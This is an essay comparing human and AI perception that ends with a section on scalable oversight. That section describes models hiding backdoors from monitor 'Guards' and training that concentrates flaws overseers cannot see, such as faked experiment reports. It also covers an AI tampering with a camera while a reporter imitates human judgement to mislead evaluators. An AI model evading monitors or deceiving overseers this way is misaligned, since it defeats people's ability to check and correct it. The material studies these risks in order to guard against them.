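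A crop contains only information that was already in the whole picture, so it is a garbling in Blackwell's sense. If a model does better with the crop, either it wasn't using everything it received, or the picture was shrunk before the model processed it. A closer look helps a model with these failures much as it would help a hurried person.

Enlarging a photograph does not help with judging depth. The width of an object in a photograph is proportional to its real width divided by its distance from the camera. A car 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 9 metres therefore appears exactly as wide as a lorry 3.6 metres wide at 18 metres, since both ratios are 0.2. Enlargement widens both by the same factor, so they remain equal. People usually get the answer right from the same flat picture, so it must contain other clues, such as where each object touches the ground, how the shadows fall and how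 big lorries normally are. A model has to combine these clues, and zooming in on one object can push some of them out of view.

Working longer also had drawbacks. Guo and colleagues describe models that examined a picture for so long that they abandoned a correct first reading. Failed attempts took a median of 81 steps and successful ones 67, though harder tasks would produce the same difference, since they take more steps and fail more often.

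Longer reasoning without tools also gave uneven results. GPT-6 Astra solved 64% of the tasks about past events at its third-highest setting for reasoning effort, but 50% at its second-highest. The difference is about seven tasks, so luck may explain part of it.

A model's performance on video also depends on how many frames it receives. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher with up to 500 frames from each clip than with 10. Some events that a model seems to overlook are therefore missing from the frames it was given.

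### Recognising an object by its outline

Researchers have suspected for years that neural networks make little use of overall shape. In 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* concluded that these networks detect short segments of an object's edges but not how the segments fit together.

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger test in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. A Swiss newspaper report, Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), describes how they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, such as fur, and some filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its overall shape. The researchers compared people with more than 200 networks of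 varied design and training. No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all the versions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether any of the 200 networks was a current frontier model. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) calls them "state-of-the-art" but names none of them. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions cats that AI interpreted as a "crossword puzzle", which is one of the 1,000 labels in ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers. At least some of the networks were therefore probably ordinary classifiers, which have to pick a label from a fixed list, rather than chatbots.

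Stronger models may no longer have this weakness. Most of the models in Athreya and Malladi's test named more silhouettes correctly than people did, although the people had seen each silhouette only briefly, which made them easier to outperform. The two studies therefore don't directly contradict each other, but together they don't support the broad claim that AI cannot recognise silhouettes.

Differences in the task can also exaggerate a gap. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a 2026 paper, used objects with the outline of one thing and the surface texture of another. People told to go by shape were right 87% of the time. Five leading networks, which received no instructions, favoured the correct shape in 35% of trials and the correct texture in 27%. To allow for the missing instructions, the paper counts either answer as correct for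 the networks, which brings them to 61% (summed before rounding), still well below 87%.

Voss reports that, according to the *iScience* paper, the gap is structural rather than a matter of data or scale. Other studies make that doubtful. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of objects into fragments. Fifty people still recognised the objects accurately when few fragments were left, while most of the more than 1,000 models did little better than guessing. But the models trained on the most pictures, around five billion, began to approach human accuracy.

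Training on the right material can help too. Doshi (2025) found that standard convolutional networks do not join separate edges into a continuous contour, but can learn to with some additional training. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested networks trained on sequences of views of the same scene and information about how the camera moved. These networks were the first to match people's accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. Their training resembled what a person experiences when walking around a table, unlike training on unrelated photographs.

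Networks also differ from one another in how they use shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used pairs of pictures made from the same pieces in different arrangements. One arrangement might show a wolf and the other an elephant, so only a perceiver that uses the arrangement can name both. The 86 models tested varied widely in how often they named both, which suggests that many networks, but not all, neglect overall shape.

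### Failing to see or failing to know

Gemini 3 Pro, which solved half of the children's puzzles, scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about pictures and diagrams in 30 subjects. That score partly reflects knowledge, since Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the pictures. But the best models also match people at naming objects in *LAION-C*'s heavily distorted pictures, where academic knowledge doesn't help. Current models are strong at naming things and at answering questions that combine pictures with academic knowledge, but much weaker at judging depth and reading social situations.

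The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes a study in which vision-language models took the tests clinicians use to find problems with a patient's vision. The models recognised everyday objects but had trouble with seemingly simpler tasks, such as identifying geometric shapes or separating two that overlap. Storrs, one of the researchers, says there are reports of patients with this pattern, but that it is "incredibly rare". People who cannot do the simple tasks usually have trouble recognising objects too. If a patient can name a teapot, a doctor can therefore assume a good deal about the rest of the patient's vision, but nobody can safely assume the same about a model that names one.

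Storrs suggests that the cause may lie in the captions that models learn from. Captions often name objects but rarely give the exact length, shape and position of the lines in a picture. A model might then register where a line is without having learned to report it. Like the verbalization bottleneck, this explanation places the problem in the link between pictures and words, but its remedy is easier. Better captions might be enough, whereas Chen and colleagues think that models may need a different design.

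Researchers could help separate the two by using the frozen-network test from the X-ray research, training a small new layer to answer the puzzles. If the layer succeeded where the model's written answers failed, the model had the information but could not use or express it. If the layer failed too, the information was probably lost earlier or stored in a form too complicated for a small layer to read.

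The training experiment on *BabyVision* suggests that models may fail different kinds of puzzles for different reasons. After training on 1,400 examples, the small Qwen model got much better at completing flat patterns, so it could probably already see what it needed and lacked practice. On the Lines Observation puzzles, it scored zero both before and after training.

### Illusions

In visual illusions, people misjudge something that a simple device can measure correctly. In a well-known example, a cylinder casts a shadow across a chessboard. A light square inside the shadow and a dark square outside it are the same shade of grey on the page, but people see the first as clearly lighter.

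The light reaching the eye from a surface equals the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. Suppose 100 units fall on the sunlit part of the board and 25 on the part in shadow. A dark square in the sun that reflects 20% sends out 20 units, and so does a light square in the shadow that reflects 80%. The visual system adjusts for the shadow, so people see the second square as having lighter paint. They would be right about a real chessboard, but on the page both squares are printed in the same shade. The same adjustment lets people recognise a white shirt at dusk.

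A network that compared only the two patches would avoid the mistake, but it would also misjudge the colour of real objects whenever a shadow fell across them. It would be immune to the illusion because it lacked a useful skill, correcting for shadows. Whether it scored above or below people would depend on whether the tester asked about the colour of the ink in the picture or the colour of the object depicted.

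Some illusions change where things appear to be. *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that primate brains shift their spatial coordinates during an illusion, while AI vision networks do not. It attributes the difference to processing that depends on what the brain has just seen, which a network that handles each picture separately would lack. Taking into account what it has just seen usually helps an animal that moves its eyes and head keep track of where things are.

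Vision-language models are harder to test because their training data includes descriptions of the famous illusions. A model may recognise the chessboard and reply that the two squares are identical without comparing them. A tester could check for this by altering the picture so that the squares differ and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

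## Does greater general ability turn the differences into a ranking?

Models improve every few months, while human eyesight stays the same. People are now better at some perceptual tasks and models at others, but if progress in AI raises every perceptual skill, models may eventually be better at all of them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every domain of interest, which is close to dominance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2008 that people place the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, but the two would be almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds. If so, a steadily improving AI would quickly pass the whole human range. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in *The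 Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Helen Toner of Georgetown University argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that AI abilities will probably stay very uneven.

An AI could lead on every dimension of ability, so Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow just from there being many dimensions. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so nothing can be best at everything. That is a better argument, but trade-offs matter less to a developer who can keep adding data and computing power. Bostrom doesn't rely on a single number either, and points out that if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. The two sides could agree that ability has many parts and still disagree about whether the parts rise together.

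### One number for many benchmarks

Among AI models, they mostly do. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and picks the values that best fit this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

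If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on it, and one with a capability of 160 should score 88%. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks link the benchmarks' scales, so the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The fit is good. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.90, partly because the index is built from the same benchmarks. If scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.73 means two benchmarks rank a random pair of models in opposite orders about 23% of the time. For a benchmark and the index, correlated at 0.90, the figure is about 14%.

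Some of this agreement comes from differences in the models' ages. A model from 2025 will score higher than one from 2019 on almost any benchmark, so benchmarks agree more when the models span many years than when they all come from a single year.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the single number leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component rises with every benchmark score and accounts for about half the variation. The second is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it tend to be strong at computer tasks that take many steps and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 scored highest on it, hence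 the name "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves them at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because it suggests that a company can build a generally strong model that is weak at vision by concentrating on something else.

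Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a larger first component, which accounted for 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks. In tests of people, the usual figure is 40% to 60%. On a similar set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so the fall might not be real.

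Scores on perceptual tasks seem to correlate less strongly with each other than scores on these benchmarks do. Besides silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi gave their 45 models three other visual tasks, such as picking the odd one out of three coloured marks. Most of the scores measured agreement with people's choices. Rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. By the same calculation, about 28% to 45% of model pairs change order from one task to another, compared with about 50% if the tasks were unrelated.

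### What nested abilities would look like

Average scores can rise together even if models solve different items. To check, researchers use a response matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a mark for right or wrong in each cell. Abilities are nested if a stronger model solves everything that a weaker one solves. Sorting the rows by strength and the columns by difficulty would then produce a staircase:

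| | Easiest item | Second | Third | Hardest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | right | right | right | wrong |
| Middle model | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Weakest model | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Psychologists call this a Guttman scale. Anyone who knows a model's total score on such a scale also knows which items it got right.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* shows a real matrix, sorted in this way, for 19 AI systems and 1,792 very hard questions. Sorting makes any matrix look a little like a staircase, and 61% of the cells are empty, so the picture alone proves little. If abilities were nested, combining several models' answers could never beat the best of those models. But the top entry, which combines models, scored 52.2%, compared with 45.7% for the best single model, Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests models solve different questions, although the combined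 system also cited web pages in its answers, and not every system answered the same questions.

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared smaller and larger vision-language models within four families, giving 29,386 questions to each of 19 models. On one set of 150 jigsaw puzzles, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while one with 30 billion scored 60%. The smaller model solved 45 puzzles that the larger one missed, and the larger one solved 9 that the smaller one missed. On a test of spotting faked images, a small InternVL model got right every question that a larger one did, plus 30 more, so their abilities were nested on that test, with the smaller model ranked higher.

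Such reversals were uncommon. Saxena and colleagues counted a case when the smaller model answered at least five more questions of some type correctly than the larger one, and found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Some must be luck, since only 133 would pass an ordinary significance test, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Several of the largest reversals also involve models that use only a tenth of their parameters at a time, so "larger" is a doubtful description. Excluding those models left 193 cases.

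General ability predicts most results, and a few exceptions would appear even if it were the only ability involved, because models guess and the index's formula predicts only a probability of success. Chance is a less likely explanation when the exceptions cluster in the same kinds of item. In Saxena and colleagues' data, 13 kinds of question produced reversals in at least three of the four families, and five of the 13 came from BLINK, a test of visual perception.

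### The inclusion argument

Another argument for a ranking needs no benchmarks. Suppose a model receives everything a person receives and can reproduce the person's judgement. Anyone who would act on the person's judgement can act on the model's copy and do equally well. If the model also detects something else, its user can use or ignore it. The person's judgement is then a garbling, in Blackwell's sense, of what the model can supply, so the model is at least as good as the person for every decision.

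The argument is valid, so it is sound if its premises are true, namely that the model has the same input, reproduces the judgement accurately, and uses this ability.

When the material is digital, such as a file of code, a person and a model often receive the same input. With physical things, the person usually gets more, because someone inspecting a machine can walk around it, touch it and listen to it, while a model may get a few frames from one camera.

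To include a person's ability, a model has to reproduce the person's judgments on the items where the person is right and the model would otherwise be wrong. High average agreement is weak evidence of this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items contain a certain flaw, and a reviewer flags 40 of the 50 and nothing else. A model that predicts "no flag" every time agrees with the reviewer on 960 items, or 96%, but catches none of the flaws.

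Human answers are also hardest to copy on those items. Adults nearly always say correctly which bin a tangled line leads to, so to predict that an adult will answer "the blue bin", a model has to work out that the line leads there. On tasks that people almost never fail, reproducing their judgement amounts to matching their skill, so the argument can show only what would follow if a model had closed a gap of this kind, not that one has.

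*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely 50 models reproduce people's answers in 258 cognitive science experiments. Many of these involve common-sense judgements, such as who is to blame when several people helped to cause an accident. The table shows the squared correlation between each model's average answers and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives an estimate of how well one group of people's answers predict another's.

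| Material | Best model | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Among models with published sizes, larger ones matched people better in all three media, as we would expect if abilities were ranked. But the gap between models and people is still wide, particularly on video and on questions about how physical objects behave. Superhuman skill doesn't seem to explain this gap. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini's answers were also most like people's where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs.

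Wu and colleagues mostly had models answer as participants would, rather than predict participants' answers, so the results may understate what a model could reproduce if trained to. After Wei and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network on people's answers, it went from barely predicting people's disagreements to predicting them well. But matching the average of many people is easier than matching one particular reviewer, whose judgement on a given item may be the one that matters.

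A model may also have an ability and not use it. *DecoyCount* (2026) asks models to count things in pictures that contain decoys, using either a neutral prompt or one with a cue towards the intended task. As Qwen3.5 models grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 14% to 19% with the neutral prompt and from 23% to 33% with the cue. *DecoyCount* concludes that scale widens the gap between the two prompts. The gap did grow in percentage points, from about 9 to 13, but the cue multiplied accuracy by similar factors, 1.6 for the small model and 1.7 for the large one. By either measure, the larger model still left much of its ability unused without the cue.

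The inclusion argument also works in the other direction. A person who can consult a model and repeat its answer is at least as good as the model alone, provided the person knows when to defer. The argument favours whichever side can consult the other, and does not show which sees better unaided.

### Where people fit on a scale built for models

The Epoch index summarises how models differ from one another. They differ mostly in size, age and amount of training, which affect almost every score. Children between 3 and 12 vary in a similar way, because their height, vocabulary and running speed all rise with age. One number would therefore predict all three quite well for a child, but not for an adult who is tall, slow and new to the language.

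The index's formula gives every benchmark one difficulty and a positive slope, so whoever has the higher capability should score higher on every benchmark. If two perceivers each lead on different benchmarks, the formula can only represent that as error. A capability value for people would have to be above the models' values to fit the results on the children's puzzles, and below the best models' values to fit the results on the heavily distorted pictures in *LAION-C*.

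Psychologists test for this problem before comparing groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI, explains that a comparison is valid only if the test items measure the same thing in both groups, a condition called measurement invariance. A test fails this condition if following a line is easier than naming a rare bird for people but harder for models of the same supposed ability. The paper demonstrates such a failure with a personality test.

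Even a sound ordering would not show how far apart abilities are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on the Epoch index need not be equal steps in ability, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. This matters for Yudkowsky's picture, which places the village idiot and Einstein close together. An index could support his claim that models will pass people without supporting his claim that the range of human ability is narrow.

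José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure intelligence in animals and machines, favours profiles over a single scale. He and his colleagues developed annotated demand levels (ADeLe), described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They use written rubrics to rate each test item on 18 scales, each for how much the item requires of one thing, such as attention or a kind of knowledge. The ratings depend on the item's content, not on who solved it, so adding or removing models doesn't change them. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

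Earlier studies disagreed about how many abilities language models have. One found three, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement largely to each study having tested a different population of models. Fixed scales would let researchers measure a person and a model on the same abilities and test, rather than assume, whether one is at least as good as the other on all of them.

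The scales have their own bias, though, because their designers chose capabilities that are meaningful to people. Before 2017, nobody would have written a rubric for telling a patient's sex from the retina. A profile based on these scales can show that people lead on a capability the designers thought of, but it will tend to miss abilities that only models have.

New tests also still show uneven skills in commercial models. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gave four of them charts of symbols that point in different directions, like those opticians use for people who can't read letters. Without extended reasoning, GPT read 97% of the symbols correctly and Gemini 43%. On a chart where every symbol pointed up, GPT was nearly perfect, while Claude and Gemini scored about 0%. Each model tended to give the same wrong direction and nearly always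 repeated its answer when asked again, so by the standard of repeated showings these errors are blind spots rather than noise. Extended reasoning raised Gemini's score only to 64%.

### More accurate and less like people

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared 84 vision networks and found that the more accurate ones relied less on the parts of a picture that people use. This was a change from earlier years, when better networks were also more like people and monkeys. The earlier trend had suggested that there was one good way to see and that networks were approaching it.

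*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports the same reversal in recordings from monkeys' brains. As networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, they became better at predicting the activity of neurons involved in recognising objects, but beyond that they became worse. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that beats people on one version of ImageNet, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019. In another comparison, people marked the parts of an image they thought most useful for recognising an object. The most human-like network captured about half of the variation in these marks, and more accurate networks captured less because they also used backgrounds and watermarks.

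None of this shows that people see better, since a network can use a watermark and still be right more often on every kind of picture in the test. The finding is relevant to the inclusion argument because a network that ignores what people use is unlikely to reproduce their judgements by default. This difference isn't inevitable. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the regions that people had marked, the networks became more like both people and monkeys.

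More recent results are mixed. Larger models match people's answers better in *CogGym*. In Athreya and Malladi's test, accuracy on silhouettes and similarity to people's errors ranked 37% of model pairs in opposite orders, so the two measures are only weakly related. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that large vision models reached about 60% of the highest possible match with human brain scans in some higher visual areas, but *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) warns that a high score of this kind may not show that a model and a brain work in similar ways. The decline that Linsley and colleagues found therefore seems tied to certain networks and training methods, not to accuracy itself.

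### Whether strong models come to represent the world alike

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data, including pictures and text, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. They argue that few representations work well for a great many tasks, so models that must do many tasks are pushed towards the same few. If brains face the same pressure, people and models should come to organise what they see in the same way and differ mainly in how much they can detect, which would make a ranking likely.

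Their main evidence uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten others that a language model represents most similarly, then counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. Better language models matched vision models more closely. The highest score was 0.16, or 1.6 matches in ten, compared with 0.1 matches in ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also accept that two models can't fully converge if one receives information that the other lacks.

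In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later tested the measurements by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures. Larger networks still scored higher on some measures. After the researchers corrected for this, models still agreed about which items are neighbours, but the trend towards agreement on the overall layout largely disappeared.

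*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with up to 15 million pictures. With so many to choose from, a vision model might pair a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model pairs its caption with one about the same make of car. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same type kept an overlap of 0.35 or more. Koepke and colleagues also found that the newest language models no longer followed the upward trend. They compare models to animal species whose perceptual worlds overlap, such as bats, which sense echoes, and ticks, which sense differences in warmth.

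Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the critics are measuring different things. The ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand, so the larger test requires finer agreement, which explains at least part of the fall. They also show that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend, so convergence on the overall layout remains an open question. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) finds that stronger language models align more with vision on a collection with visually informative captions, at least when strength is measured by tests of general knowledge.

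Both sides accept that vision and language models agree on coarse categories, and Koepke and colleagues found that this agreement stays stable as the collection grows. The dispute is about fine structure. For example, models could agree completely that a picture shows a maze but disagree on the way out. The dispute matters here because many of the gaps between people and models also involve fine structure, such as the path of a line or the exact shape of a missing piece.

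### What would favour each side

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers haven't trained for and checking whether the scores follow the general index. For perception, the most informative version would be a series of secret tests written by people looking for things humans still do better. If each new generation of models matched people at first sight on every kind of item, including kinds no developer had worked on, that would be strong evidence for a ranking. So would a model that predicted individual people's judgements as accurately as those people reproduce them when asked again, especially on items the model would otherwise get wrong.

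The case that greater general ability does not produce a ranking would be stronger if gaps remained on the same kinds of item while average scores rose, especially if models from different companies shared those gaps. It would also be stronger if training on one kind of puzzle closed the gap there but not on similar puzzles, as happened when Chen and colleagues' small Qwen model improved at completing patterns but not at following lines.

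A gap that closes soon after its discovery is harder to interpret. General progress may have been about to close it anyway, or a developer may have trained on similar examples. If each gap needs such targeted training to close, models could eventually outperform people on every published test and still fall short on kinds of item that nobody had thought to test. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to keep some kinds of item out of publication and training, then check whether the gaps on those items close as fast as the well-known ones.

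## What happens to scalable oversight if each side misses what the other sees?

Overseers have to work while some of these gaps remain. Yet much of the research on scalable oversight calls one side weak and the other strong, as if their abilities were ranked.

### Where oversight research assumes an order

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether people could train models more capable than themselves. They used a small language model, the weak supervisor, in place of the person. It labelled a set of examples, making mistakes as it went, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels and treated its accuracy as the ceiling. Their measure of success is

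performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when its training also rewarded confident answers.

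The ceiling represents the strong model's knowledge, so it leaves out any knowledge that only the supervisor has. The measure also averages over kinds of item, so a student could recover 80% of the gap and still copy all its supervisor's mistakes on one kind. Burns and colleagues add that people may not make mistakes the way small models do. Future models will probably have learned a lot about how people make judgments, which could make human mistakes easier to copy.

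*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then mark the results. This requires experts who can recognise every right answer. If the task were judging sex from retinal photographs, ophthalmologists couldn't serve as the experts, because before training they did no better than chance.

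In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts. They left out of the results two of the ten participants, who broke the expected order by beating the model without its help. One scored 84% on exam questions, where the others averaged 57%, and one scored 89% on questions about a story too long to read in the time allowed, where the others averaged 49%. On the exam questions, the remaining participants working alone averaged 57.2%, the same as the model when it was simply asked for an answer, but the participants and the model had different strengths. Participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, and with its help they did better than either had alone.

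Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use numbers for the two sides. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something, such as hiding a backdoor in a program. Each model gets two Elo ratings, like those of chess players, one for each role. The Guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and Houdini's:

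chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, and a 9% chance when Houdini is 400 points ahead. Each rating is a function of one score for general ability. As that score increases, the rating stays flat until the model is able to play, then rises in a straight line, then levels off when more ability no longer helps.

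In debate, greater general ability helped judges but not debaters, while in the backdoor game it helped Houdini more than the Guard. Engels and colleagues also calculate how often oversight would succeed with a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one that then joins the chain. With 400 points of general ability between the first overseer and the final model, the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, where a judge who guesses would be right half the time, and 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in the other three games.

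A single rating can't distinguish a Guard that catches nine in ten attacks of every kind from one that catches all attacks of nine kinds and none of a tenth. Both win 90% of games if the ten kinds are equally common. But a Houdini that discovers the tenth kind wins every game against the second Guard from then on. People also have no obvious place on this scale, just as they have none on the Epoch index. Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors were often obvious to humans, yet only three of the model Guards found the one they print as an example.

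### What a second checker adds

Suppose a person misses 20% of flaws and a model misses 15%. If the person also misses every flaw the model misses, the two together still miss 15%, and the person adds nothing. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%.

The second checker also raises false alarms. The table assumes 100 flawed items and 1,000 sound ones, and that the two checkers' errors are independent. The person wrongly flags 5% of sound items and the model 10%.

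| Who has to flag an item | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 80 | 50 |
| The model | 85 | 100 |
| Either | 97 | 145 |
| Both | 68 | 5 |

Compared with using the model alone, adding the person under the "either" rule catches 12 more flaws but raises 45 more false alarms. If the person also missed every flaw the model missed, the rule would add those 45 false alarms without catching any more flaws. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm, as it does for a single detector.

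### How training on approval changes the flaws

Whether two checkers' misses are independent is a property of a fixed set of work, but during training the work changes in response to the checker. As a second illustration, suppose an overseer catches 95% of visible flaws and none of a hidden kind. The first row below gives a hypothetical mix of 200 flaws, and the second gives the mix after a model is trained to win the overseer's approval.

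| | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | Caught | Share caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 180 | 20 | 171 | 85.5% | 29 |
| After training | 50 | 150 | 47.5 | 23.75% | 152.5 |

The overseer is exactly as good at finding each kind of flaw as before. Training looks like a success to the overseer because the number of flaws found has dropped by 72%, but the number that get through has risen fivefold.

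An overseer's catch rate can fall even as fewer flaws get through. If training removed 130 visible flaws and left the 20 hidden ones alone, the overseer would catch 47.5 flaws out of 70. That is 68%, a lower share than before, but only 22.5 flaws would get through instead of 29. Training does harm when it multiplies hidden flaws, which can happen if they are an easier way to win approval than sound work. For instance, a model that learns to write a convincing report of an experiment may no longer need to run it properly.

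*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation will concentrate their mistakes in those that reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts that many of the mistakes will be unlike human ones. A reviewer who has spent years learning where colleagues go wrong would then look in the wrong places, even if the mistakes were easy to see.

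### Flaws that only people see

An overseer's options for dealing with a flaw depend on which side can see it. When people see a flaw that models miss, ordinary feedback can work. For example, if a model misjudges whether a vehicle will fit into a parking space, people can mark the answer wrong and train the model on the correction.

The danger is that people may never see the flaws they could catch. They can't read everything a model produces, so an organisation may have another model screen the output and pass on only what looks suspicious. This is the "both" rule in the table, since an item is rejected only if the model flags it and the person agrees. It catches 68 flaws, 12 fewer than the person would have caught by reading everything. A written summary can have the same effect. If a model describes a picture wrongly and the overseer reads only the description, the overseer can't use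 their better eyesight to catch the mistake.

People can also read a random sample of what the screening model let through. Rare flaws take longer to find this way than common ones. If one in 1,000 passed items has a particular flaw, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including an example.

### Flaws that only models see

When only the model can detect a flaw, people can ask it, but getting it to report what it knows is hard. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why, using the example of an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the building's many machines. One part predicts what the security camera will show after any given sequence of actions, and another searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera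 so that the diamond still seems to be there.

To predict the false picture correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a "reporter", a part that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure what happened, in the hope that it will keep answering truthfully in cases too complicated for them to check.

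Two very different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor represents into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers match wherever people judge correctly, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. They differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the answer matters. If people mislabel some training cases, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes.

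In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into theorems. They call a fact latent for a person who cannot observe it directly, and give two reasons why an AI system might know more about it. The system may have better access, as the astronomer Johann Galle did in 1846 when he saw Neptune through a telescope, while others had only inferred the planet from the orbit of Uranus. Or the person and the system may receive the same data but only the system can interpret it, as when a drone sends its operator raw laser measurements of nearby objects. Retinal photographs are an example of the second.

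One theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method selects systems only by their performance in training, the resulting system may simulate the evaluator instead of being honest. Another theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes in training follow a pattern that the system can learn. In that case, every system that performs optimally under the evaluator's feedback simulates the evaluator.

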